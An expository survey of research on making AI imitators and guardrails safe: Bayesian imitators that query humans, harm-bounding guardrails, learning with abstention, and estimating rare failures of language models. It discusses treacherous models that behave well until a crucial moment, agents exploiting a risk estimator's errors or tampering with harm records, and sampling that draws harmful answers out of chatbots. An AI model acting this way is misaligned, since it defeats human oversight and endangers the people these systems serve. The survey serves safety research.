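The bound depends on the true model staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, so the true model is on the list with some prior weight *w*. Their Theorem 2 states that it then stays in the top set at every step, forever, with probability at least

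1 − α/*w*.

Each time the human acts, Bayes' rule multiplies a rival's weight, relative to the true model's, by π(*a*)/*h*(*a*), where π(*a*) and *h*(*a*) are the rival's and the human's probabilities for the action taken. The average of this factor over the human's possible actions is Σ *h*(*a*) · π(*a*)/*h*(*a*), which is at most 1. A rival can therefore gain on the true model by luck, but not on average, so 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight never rises on average. It starts at 1/*w*, and by a standard inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/*w*. If it never does, the true model's weight stays above α, so the true model stays in the top set.

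For example, if *w* is one in a million, α must be 10⁻⁸ to make the probability 99%. The developer has to estimate *w* without knowing which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on this.

In the remaining 1% of cases, the imitator might approve lethal doses, so a hospital that wants a total risk of one in a million has to make α/*w* at least that small.

### How often does it have to ask?

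An imitator that always queried would match the human perfectly and save no work. Theorem 1 limits the querying. With *A* possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

*s* = *A* · (24/*w* + 12)/α³.

Because this sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, although the queries may never stop. The theorem makes no assumption about the environment, so it also holds against an attacker who looks for disagreements. θ is cubed because the imitator learns only when it asks. Its models' squared errors on the human's observed answers have a finite expected sum, but it observes an answer only with probability θ.

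The bound is extremely loose. With two actions, ten equally likely models and α = 0.001, *s* is about 5 × 10¹¹. Cohen and colleagues' argument limits the expected number of queries in *T* steps to *s*^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3). That limit is below *T* only after about 500 billion steps, which would take about seven million years at the pharmacy. Reducing α/*w* from one in a hundred to one in a million would multiply *s* by 10¹².

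Cohen and colleagues' simulation needed far fewer queries than this. In it, a travel agent has three clients, each with four preferences, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each preference, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the choices so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences.

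In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled about 4% of the recommendations. If the models had equal prior weights, *s* would be about 10⁵⁰.

The imitator was also very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the posterior overwhelmingly favoured a model that assigned a probability of 0.22 to one combination of choices for one client. Other models in the top set assigned it between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11.

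The simulation shows that the theorem can greatly overstate the number of queries, but it tests an easy case. The list of models is short and includes the true one, and even the less frequent clients each ask roughly 2,000 times. The simulation doesn't test a context that comes up only once.

### From one step to a whole run

To compare whole runs, Cohen and colleagues need a condition they call fairness, which requires the environment and the human to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. The condition would fail if a doctor trusted a message less because a machine wrote it, or if a pharmacist became careless because the imitator was handling most requests.

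If fairness holds and the true model stays in the top set, the imitator is at most (1 + θ₁) · (1 + θ₂) · … times as likely as the human to produce a given run, with one factor for each step. A run that the human could never produce therefore remains impossible at any length, but the bound allows a run that is unlikely for the human to be far more likely for the imitator. With θ = 0.5 at each of 100 steps, the product is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

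Their Theorem 4 limits the KL divergence from the imitator to the human, the direction that matters for harm. Over *T* steps, this divergence grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero, but the total doesn't. Michael Cohen (2021) says in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about these results, that his bound on the total won't approach zero however much data there is.

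Theorem 5 concerns any bad event that can occur within *T* steps. If its probability would be *p* with the human in charge throughout, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

*T*²*s* / [3 ln *z* − 3 ln ln(1 + *z*)]³, where *z* = [*T*²*s*/(27*p*)]^(1/3).

This bound approaches zero as *p* does, but only about as fast as 1/[ln(1/*p*)]³. In the example with ten models, *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ for the bound to fall to 1%, even for a single step. The simple bound for one history is 2*p* in the same case. Theorem 5 is weak because Theorem 1 limits only the average number of queries, and a very unlikely event might occur only in runs with unusually many.

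A developer could get a better bound by having the system keep a running product of the factors 1 + θ and give the human any step that would push the product above some limit *K*. The probability of a bad event is then at most *K* · *p*, plus α/*w* for the chance that the true model drops out. With *K* = 10, an event that has a probability of one in a million under the human has a probability of at most ten in a million, plus α/*w*, under the system. However, Theorem 1 bounds the sum of θ³, not the sum of θ, so the product may keep growing, and the human might eventually have to handle every step where the models disagree at all.

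### Models that differ only in rare contexts

The worst feature of the query bound is its dependence on *w*, the prior weight of the true model. Since α must be smaller than *w*, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/*w*⁴, and doubling the number of equally likely models multiplies it by about 16. A list broad enough to include a true model of a real person would give that model a tiny prior weight.

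Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long period in which the human makes every choice. If each answer rules out half of the remaining models, the true model's weight doubles every time, and a few dozen answers can make up for a very small *w*. An archive of the pharmacist's replies could serve the same purpose. But it can't distinguish between models that differ only in contexts it doesn't contain.

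Paul Christiano gives an extreme example in the discussion of the forum post. Suppose there are *N* equally likely models and *N* decisions that could each be catastrophic. At every decision, exactly one model disagrees with the rest. The disagreeing model is the true one at only one decision, where all the others propose the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask the human at all *N*. Any safe method would need about 1/*w* queries here, so a better proof can't remove the dependence on *w* entirely.

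In the pharmacy, if the models treat every combination of drugs as a separate question, the imitator has to ask about each one the first time it appears. To ask less often, it needs a prior that favours models in which the pharmacist treats similar drugs alike. But a prior that favours them too strongly gives little weight to models in which the pharmacist makes an unusual exception, and α must then be even smaller.

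Christiano is most concerned about treacherous models, which predict the human accurately until a crucial moment and then predict something harmful. While the true model is in the top set, a treacherous model can make this imitator query the human but can't make it do harm. The difficulty is that many such models could cause many queries. Michael Cohen expects most wrong models to fail early, so the number of queries would initially grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. He thinks it would then be roughly proportional to the total weight of the treacherous models divided by the weight of the true one, which he considers acceptable. Christiano replies that if a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one, this ratio could be about 2¹⁰⁰.

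Vanessa Kosoy sketches a method that needs fewer queries when the human chooses between two actions and always acts the same way in a given history. She assumes that the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. The imitator adds up the weight of the remaining models that predict each action. It takes the leading action if the lead is more than ε or if every remaining model predicts that action, and otherwise asks the human. Early on, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model, so the imitator makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries in total. Christiano accepts this count but thinks ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

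All of this assumes realizability. Without it, the posterior may never converge. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin when the only two models on the list give heads a 60% and a 40% chance. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that if the best available model of the human makes a bad event unlikely, their imitator will too, but they have not proved it.

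### Approximating the top set

Nobody can run this imitator with a realistic list of models. A language model is closer to the weighted average, which can give too much probability to things people don't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why we should expect this in new situations. An open-minded Bayesian imitator lacks the evidence to rule out actions that the human would never take, and simple actions should be especially hard for it to rule out.

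Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. A second system played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole limit to move towards silence. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour that has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under Mixtral. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing.

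Replacing the average with the minimum over the top set would solve this problem in theory. The minimum never exceeds the human's probability, so any system within 10 nats of the minimum is also within 10 nats of the human. But the researchers know of no practical way to compute it, and no leading language model works like this. They suggest an ensemble (several separately trained models) as a possible step, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

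Robotics researchers have used ensembles this way for years. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum by imitating an expert controller. During training, the networks controlled the pendulum only when the variance of their outputs, used as a measure of uncertainty, was low and their average action was close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues assume that experts stay away from danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. This assumption is reasonable for a robot near a wall, but less so for an AI handling requests, because a lethal request can look much like a routine one.

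The top set is safe because it keeps the possibility that the pharmacist refuses the rare combination until the pharmacist's answers count against it. An ensemble lacks this property because it contains only the models that a few training runs produced, and these may all approve the dose. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses an ensemble's variance as a training signal meant to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below the warning threshold, so the signal was almost always positive.

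Later methods add other signals. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, ThriftyDAgger asks for help when its ensemble disagrees or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task, so its success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes Diff-DAgger, which uses the imitator's training loss instead of an ensemble to decide when to ask. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) learns when to ask from examples of a supervisor stepping in. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, it needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, but its tests did not involve real people.

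These methods can use an expert's time well, but they don't guarantee the bound for every history. The bound holds only if the models consulted include the true model, or one that is no more likely to do harm.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to harm. Their models, which they call theories, describe the world instead of the human. Before a system acts, each theory assigns a probability that the proposed action will cause harm in the current context, and a guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, an unknown one of whom is right. A majority could outvote that person, but the highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk.

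Their first result assumes independent observations from a fixed source and a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one. With enough data, the true theory has more posterior weight than any other. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted risk. Another theory can have a larger product than the true one only by predicting a higher risk, so from then on the chosen theory never understates the risk in any context. The result does not establish how much data is enough.

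The second result uses the same top set and allows observations to depend on one another and on the system's own actions. If α is less than δ · *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk at every step and in every context is at most the highest risk that any theory in the top set predicts. This follows because the true theory stays in the set. A simpler bound, which needs no top set, is the largest product of weight and risk divided by δ · *w*.

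Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the risk of approving a dose under each is 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.9, respectively. The average risk is 9%, so a guardrail that blocks average risks above 10% would allow the approval. A guardrail that applies the same threshold to the highest risk in the top set, which is 90%, would block it. With *w* = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the simpler version gives a bound of 90, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

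Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and collects a random reward. The game lasts at most 25 steps, and it explodes and ends early if a reward is too high. The average rewards depend on ten hidden bits, so there are 1,024 theories. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With a very small α, the guardrail based on the top set blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes did worse, with both more explosions and less reward. For the bound to hold with 99% confidence in this game, α has to be below about 0.00001, so the theory guarantees safety only at very cautious settings.

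Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per step. If every step carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. The limit per step therefore has to be lower when there are more steps.

For larger values of α, the highest risk estimate in the top set matched or exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, so the average over all actions did not reveal the failures on the ones that mattered most.

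Unlike the imitator, the guardrail has no theorem that limits its caution. A simple theory that fits all the data may predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues don't know how much this would limit a system. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. The guardrail also needs data about harm, and data can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, both interpretations stay in the top set until the records are first wrong. If the correct one counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

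*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which includes a posterior over theories. A later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 50.1% adds only 0.004, so this measure is much more sensitive to changes in the risk of rare harms.

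Any practical version would have to estimate these risks with a trained network, which can itself fail in rare contexts. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the estimator's errors.

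## Can asking for help work without a Bayesian model of the human?

The Bayesian imitator needs a list of models that includes the true one, and it may ask for help very often if the true model has little prior weight. Other methods don't use prior weights. Some ask whenever the data don't determine the answer, and others ask when a context is too far from any the human has already handled.

### Answering only when certain

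*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that can answer "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. An opponent picks the true rule from a list the learner has, then picks every input. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within a set accuracy or answer "I don't know" and see the output, possibly with noise. The run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the chance of this must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a limit that holds for every sequence of inputs.

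*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention carries a finite one. The guarantee doesn't assume any distribution of inputs, so it also covers rare and hostile contexts. *Reliable prediction* considers using this kind of learning to predict human answers where the predictions are reliable and to gather training data elsewhere.

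If the list of rules is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple method works. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and predicts only when all of them agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to stop it. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

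Other simple rules make the method impractical. If the pharmacist approves every combination of three drugs except possibly one, any new combination could be the exception, so with 1,000 drugs the learner may have to ask about 166 million times. A learner allowed a single mistake would never have to ask, because it could approve everything until the pharmacist corrected it, but its mistake would be approving the lethal combination.

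Li and colleagues give another hard case. Suppose the pharmacist approves a request only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from *n* possible conditions. A learner that withholds approval when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) "I don't know" answers. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers. An approval shows that none of the request's unmet conditions is on the list, while a refusal shows only that at least one of them is.

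In this example the mistakes are all needless refusals, which a hospital might accept. If the pharmacist instead refused only when every condition on the list was met, the corresponding learner would make its mistakes by approving when it should refuse.

The number of questions about a dose cutoff has no limit when an opponent picks the doses. Random behaviour increases the number of questions needed even for a single request. Estimating one approval probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 answers by Li and colleagues' bound.

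### Matching a mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows some mistakes but limits the total harm from them. In each round the agent sees an input, then either acts or queries a mentor, who chooses the action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all *T* rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

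Expected regret and the share of rounds with a query must both approach zero for large *T*. An ordinary learner needs only a low average loss, which is much easier to achieve. If it made 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each mistake carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the average risk per round would be 1 in 100,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would be about 4 in 100,000.

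The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect but must always take the same action for the same input, so the results don't cover a pharmacist who sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the same request.

The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization to draw conclusions about inputs it hasn't asked about. Under this assumption, if the agent faces input *x* and copies what the mentor did for another input, *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant *L*.

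This is weaker than requiring the pharmacist's behaviour to change slowly. The pharmacist may approve 40 milligrams and refuse 41, as long as approving 41 is only slightly riskier than refusing it.

### Why occasional queries are not enough

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if queries become rare, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor certainly avoids catastrophe but the agent almost certainly doesn't. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent has the whole list in advance.

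The proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin flip decides which. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as *L* allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore reveals nothing about any other.

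With *L* = 1, 100 million rounds, 10,000 queries and a million sections, at least 99% of the sections never receive a query. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action in about 50 million rounds. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 4 million, so the chance of surviving them all is about 4 in a million.

The proof uses more sections than there are queries but fewer than there are rounds. If there were only 10,000 sections, the agent could query every one. If there were 100 million, each would be so narrow that the risk in its middle would be tiny, and even an agent that guessed throughout would have about an 88% chance of surviving.

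### What makes the problem solvable

The construction works because the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem excludes this case by assuming that the rule belongs to a class the agent knows in advance, which is a form of realizability. The class must also be simple in one of two ways.

- It has finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks every input can force on the best possible deterministic learner.
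- It has finite VC dimension, the measure of complexity in Rejectron's bound, and the inputs are smoothed, so an opponent can't pick one exactly.

The rule with one forbidden drug combination has a Littlestone dimension of 1, even though learning it took millions of questions under the "knows what it knows" standard. A dose cutoff has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. Blanchard and colleagues note that a finite VC dimension is enough to learn from random inputs, but not to limit mistakes when an opponent chooses them.

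The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives a weight to each of a finite set of rules that approximates the class. In each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule at random, favouring those with more weight. That rule proposes an action.
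3. The agent looks for the nearest recorded input for which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is more than a distance *r* away, the agent queries the mentor and records the input and the answer.
4. If it is within *r*, the agent takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes. The distance test limits the cost of each one, since by local generalization an action that the mentor took within distance *r* adds at most *L* · *r* to the risk. The difference between the two products of payoffs is no larger than the sum of the added risks, so

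regret ≤ (number of mistakes) · *L* · *r*.

With 50 mistakes that each add at most 1 in 10,000, the total added risk is at most 0.5%.

A smaller *r* reduces the harm a mistake can do but makes more inputs unfamiliar. With *n* numerical inputs, the number of points that fit into the space at least *r* apart grows like 1/*r*^*n*. The agent uses a smaller *r* for a longer planned run, which is how the total risk can fall as *T* grows.

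### How slowly the bounds improve

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) and the number of queries grows like *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)), so the share of rounds with a query shrinks like *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)).

| Numerical inputs | Regret | Number of queries | Rounds needed to halve the regret | Rounds needed to halve the share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
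| 1 | *T*^(−1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | 8 times as many | 64 times as many |
| 10 | *T*^(−1/21) | *T*^(41/42) | 2.1 million times as many | 4.4 trillion times as many |

The regret bound also contains a factor of log *T*, which makes it even weaker for ten inputs. The product *T*^(−1/21) · ln *T* keeps rising until *T* is about 1.3 billion. If the remaining constants equal 1, the bound doesn't drop below 1, and so gives no information, until *T* exceeds 10^41. Language models encode text in far more than ten dimensions, though the texts people actually write may vary in fewer ways.

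Running the algorithm as written is also infeasible for most problems. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, one numerical input and a million rounds, the set of approximating rules may contain up to about 10^56 rules. The bounds also grow in proportion to the number of possible actions. This isn't a problem for a system that only approves or withholds approval, but it makes the bounds useless for a system whose action is a whole written reply.

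Plaut and colleagues give a much better algorithm for the dose cutoff, which works even if an opponent picks every dose. It splits the range of doses into *g* intervals per unit of length, asks the mentor once in each interval where a dose falls, and reuses the answer there. After *T*/*g* rounds in the same interval, it splits that interval in half and asks again. If the mentor's answer changes at most *K* − 1 times along the range, the regret is at most 2*LKT*/*g*².

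For a single cutoff, *K* is 2. Suppose doses run from 0 to 1, *L* = 1, and the pharmacy expects a million requests. With *g* = 20,000, the added risk over all requests is at most 1%, and the pharmacist answers at most 100,000 questions. The agent's mistakes all fall near the cutoff, where by assumption they do little harm.

### When one mistake is fatal

If local generalization fails, a mistake may be fatal no matter how similar the input is to earlier ones. In the extreme case, the payoff is 1 when the agent matches the mentor and 0 when it doesn't. The agent must then make no mistakes, as in "knows what it knows" learning.

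Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible with rare queries even if the inputs are random and the class has finite VC dimension. They again divide the range into sections, but now the mentor acts differently in only one of them. With a million sections and 10,000 queries, the agent has at most a 1% chance of querying in that section. Over 100 million rounds, about 100 inputs fall there. If the agent acts the same way in every section, it is wrong on all of them, and if it acts differently in a section it hasn't queried, it has almost certainly picked the wrong one.

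The rare drug combination is an exception of this kind. The Bayesian imitator avoids the impossibility result by giving the true model a fixed prior weight. But if the exception could be in any of a million equally likely places, that weight is one in a million, and Christiano's example shows that any safe method may then need about a million queries.

### Actions with lasting effects

An agent usually has to do more than avoid catastrophe, and its actions may change which inputs it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that nobody can reset. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which until it has chosen.

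The new result compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that traps itself does not score well just by acting as well as possible inside the trap. Local generalization now also applies to state transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the distribution of the next state may change, in total variation, by at most *L* times the distance between the two states.

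Plaut and colleagues then prove that if an algorithm keeps the sum of the added risks in the catastrophe model below some number *R*, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most (*T* + 1) · *R* in total reward. This is because the agent rarely ends up in states that the mentor would have avoided. If *R* is 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the largest possible reward.

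Plaut and colleagues' final algorithm requires the same kind of simple rule class as before. With *n* numerical inputs, both its regret and its number of queries grow like *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), which is *T*^(3/4) for one input and *T*^(21/22) for ten. With ten, halving the average loss per step takes about 4 million times as many steps. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve this considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

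A successor, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), removes the mentor. Its agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward changes gradually with the input and is positive at one familiar input.

The algorithm abstains on every input more than ln *T* away from that point, where *T* is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this distance is about 14. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that this is harmful. For *n*-dimensional inputs, the regret grows roughly like *T*^((*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)), plus the expected number of inputs beyond the limit.

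Liaw and Plaut also show that some caution is unavoidable. If very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always tries the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far away, no agent can learn safely whether the policy works there. Their agent, which doesn't imitate anyone, finds out which actions are harmful by taking them. That may be acceptable when losses are small, but a hospital can't find out which doses are lethal by giving them to patients.

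### Similar inputs with opposite answers

All the distance-based methods depend on nearby inputs carrying similar risks. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one showing a spot 3 millimetres wide and the other a spot 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, local generalization could fail for an encoding that simply records the size. They reply that a better encoding would place the two X-rays far apart, because they differ in the way that matters. The agent only needs to measure how far a new input is from the earlier ones, and doesn't need the encoding itself or the value of *L*.

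This reply is correct, but measuring the distance is the hardest part of the problem. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. An imperfect detector could rate a lethal request as close to a routine one that the pharmacist approved. The agent would then act without asking, and an attacker could search for such requests.

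Even when the assumption holds, a steep rise in risk can make it useless. Suppose doses run from 0 to 100 milligrams, and 40 milligrams is safe but 41 is fatal. On a scale from 0 to 1, these doses are 0.01 apart, so *L* must be at least 100. In the dose example, that raises the bound on added risk from 1% to 100%. Getting the bound back to 1% takes ten times as many intervals, which raises the limit on queries to a million, one for every request.

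Such jumps are probably common in text, because adding a single "not" can reverse the right answer. A learned encoding may place the messages with and without "not" far apart if its training data showed that the difference matters. But it would have to place the request about the rare drug combination far from the routine requests even though its training data contained no record of the danger.

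## Can testing or verification find the contexts where an imitator fails?

An imitator that asks for help or declines needs some sign that a context is dangerous. A developer could instead look for dangerous contexts before release, by testing the imitator or proving properties of its behavior.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the hospital draws 3,000 requests at random from its ordinary traffic, and the imitator handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the average failure rate.

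The rare drug combination appears in 1 request in 10,000, so the probability that none of the 3,000 tests includes it is 0.9999^3000, or 0.74. An imitator that approves every lethal dose would therefore probably pass. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, or 150 days of requests. Meeting the earlier target for irreversible harm, a failure rate of 1 in 100 billion, would take 300 billion tests.

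These limits apply only to requests from the distribution that the hospital sampled. The test results support no conclusion about requests outside that distribution, because the imitator could respond to them in any way without changing the results.

The hospital could write 3,000 requests that all involve the rare combination and get the same 0.1% limit for that combination. But it would have to know about the combination first, and the limit would still apply only to an average over the wordings the testers chose.

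Testing each request once can also miss failures, because the imitator's replies are partly random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained chatbots 313 harmful questions without disguising them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it instead picked tokens with some randomness and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant chatbot, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

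### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling needs fewer samples than drawing replies directly from the original model. The tester draws replies from a second model that fails more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the imitator approves a certain lethal dose once in 10,000 replies, and an altered copy approves it half the time. The tester gives each approval from the copy a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About half of the copy's replies are approvals, so the weighted average is about 0.0001, the imitator's true rate. With 500 replies from the copy, the standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. If the tester drew 500 replies from the imitator itself, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no approvals.

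Angell and colleagues made the altered copies by shifting a model's internal activations towards unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another prompt with the same meaning.

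Importance sampling can also search over prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they knew from running the models on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about as much computing as 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always return zero. Importance sampling, which favoured inputs that made the target token more likely, gave the best estimates.

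### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk of catastrophe in a similar way, from a network's structure. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling, but this is correct only if the features are independent. If they always occur together, the probability is 1%.

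Wu and Hilton tested a method that relies on such an assumption. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, as if the two were unrelated, turning 65,536 real inputs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate them. Their own method works in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and raises the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of five stages, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. This method was less biased than recombination, but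 its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, so a hospital worried about lethal approvals might prefer it.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since estimated the probability of rare events without running any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the averages and correlations of the inputs, along with some finer statistics, and calculate how each layer of a network changes them. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. With the same amount of computing, sampling would be less accurate than guessing zero.

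The method works for simple networks with random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. If someone solved it, a developer could train a model to lower its estimated risk of an event that never occurs in the training data. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to training it on the failures the search has found.

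Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, test large chatbots with a staged method that needs only the models' replies. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long replies, and ten of those models for repetitive replies too. The method could estimate the probability of these behaviours with as few as 200 evaluations. But it generates prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use. Generating the prompts differently gives different probabilities for the same model.

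### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a test to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *q* that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled reply shows it. They convert *q* into the score −ln(−ln *q*), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score in deployment.

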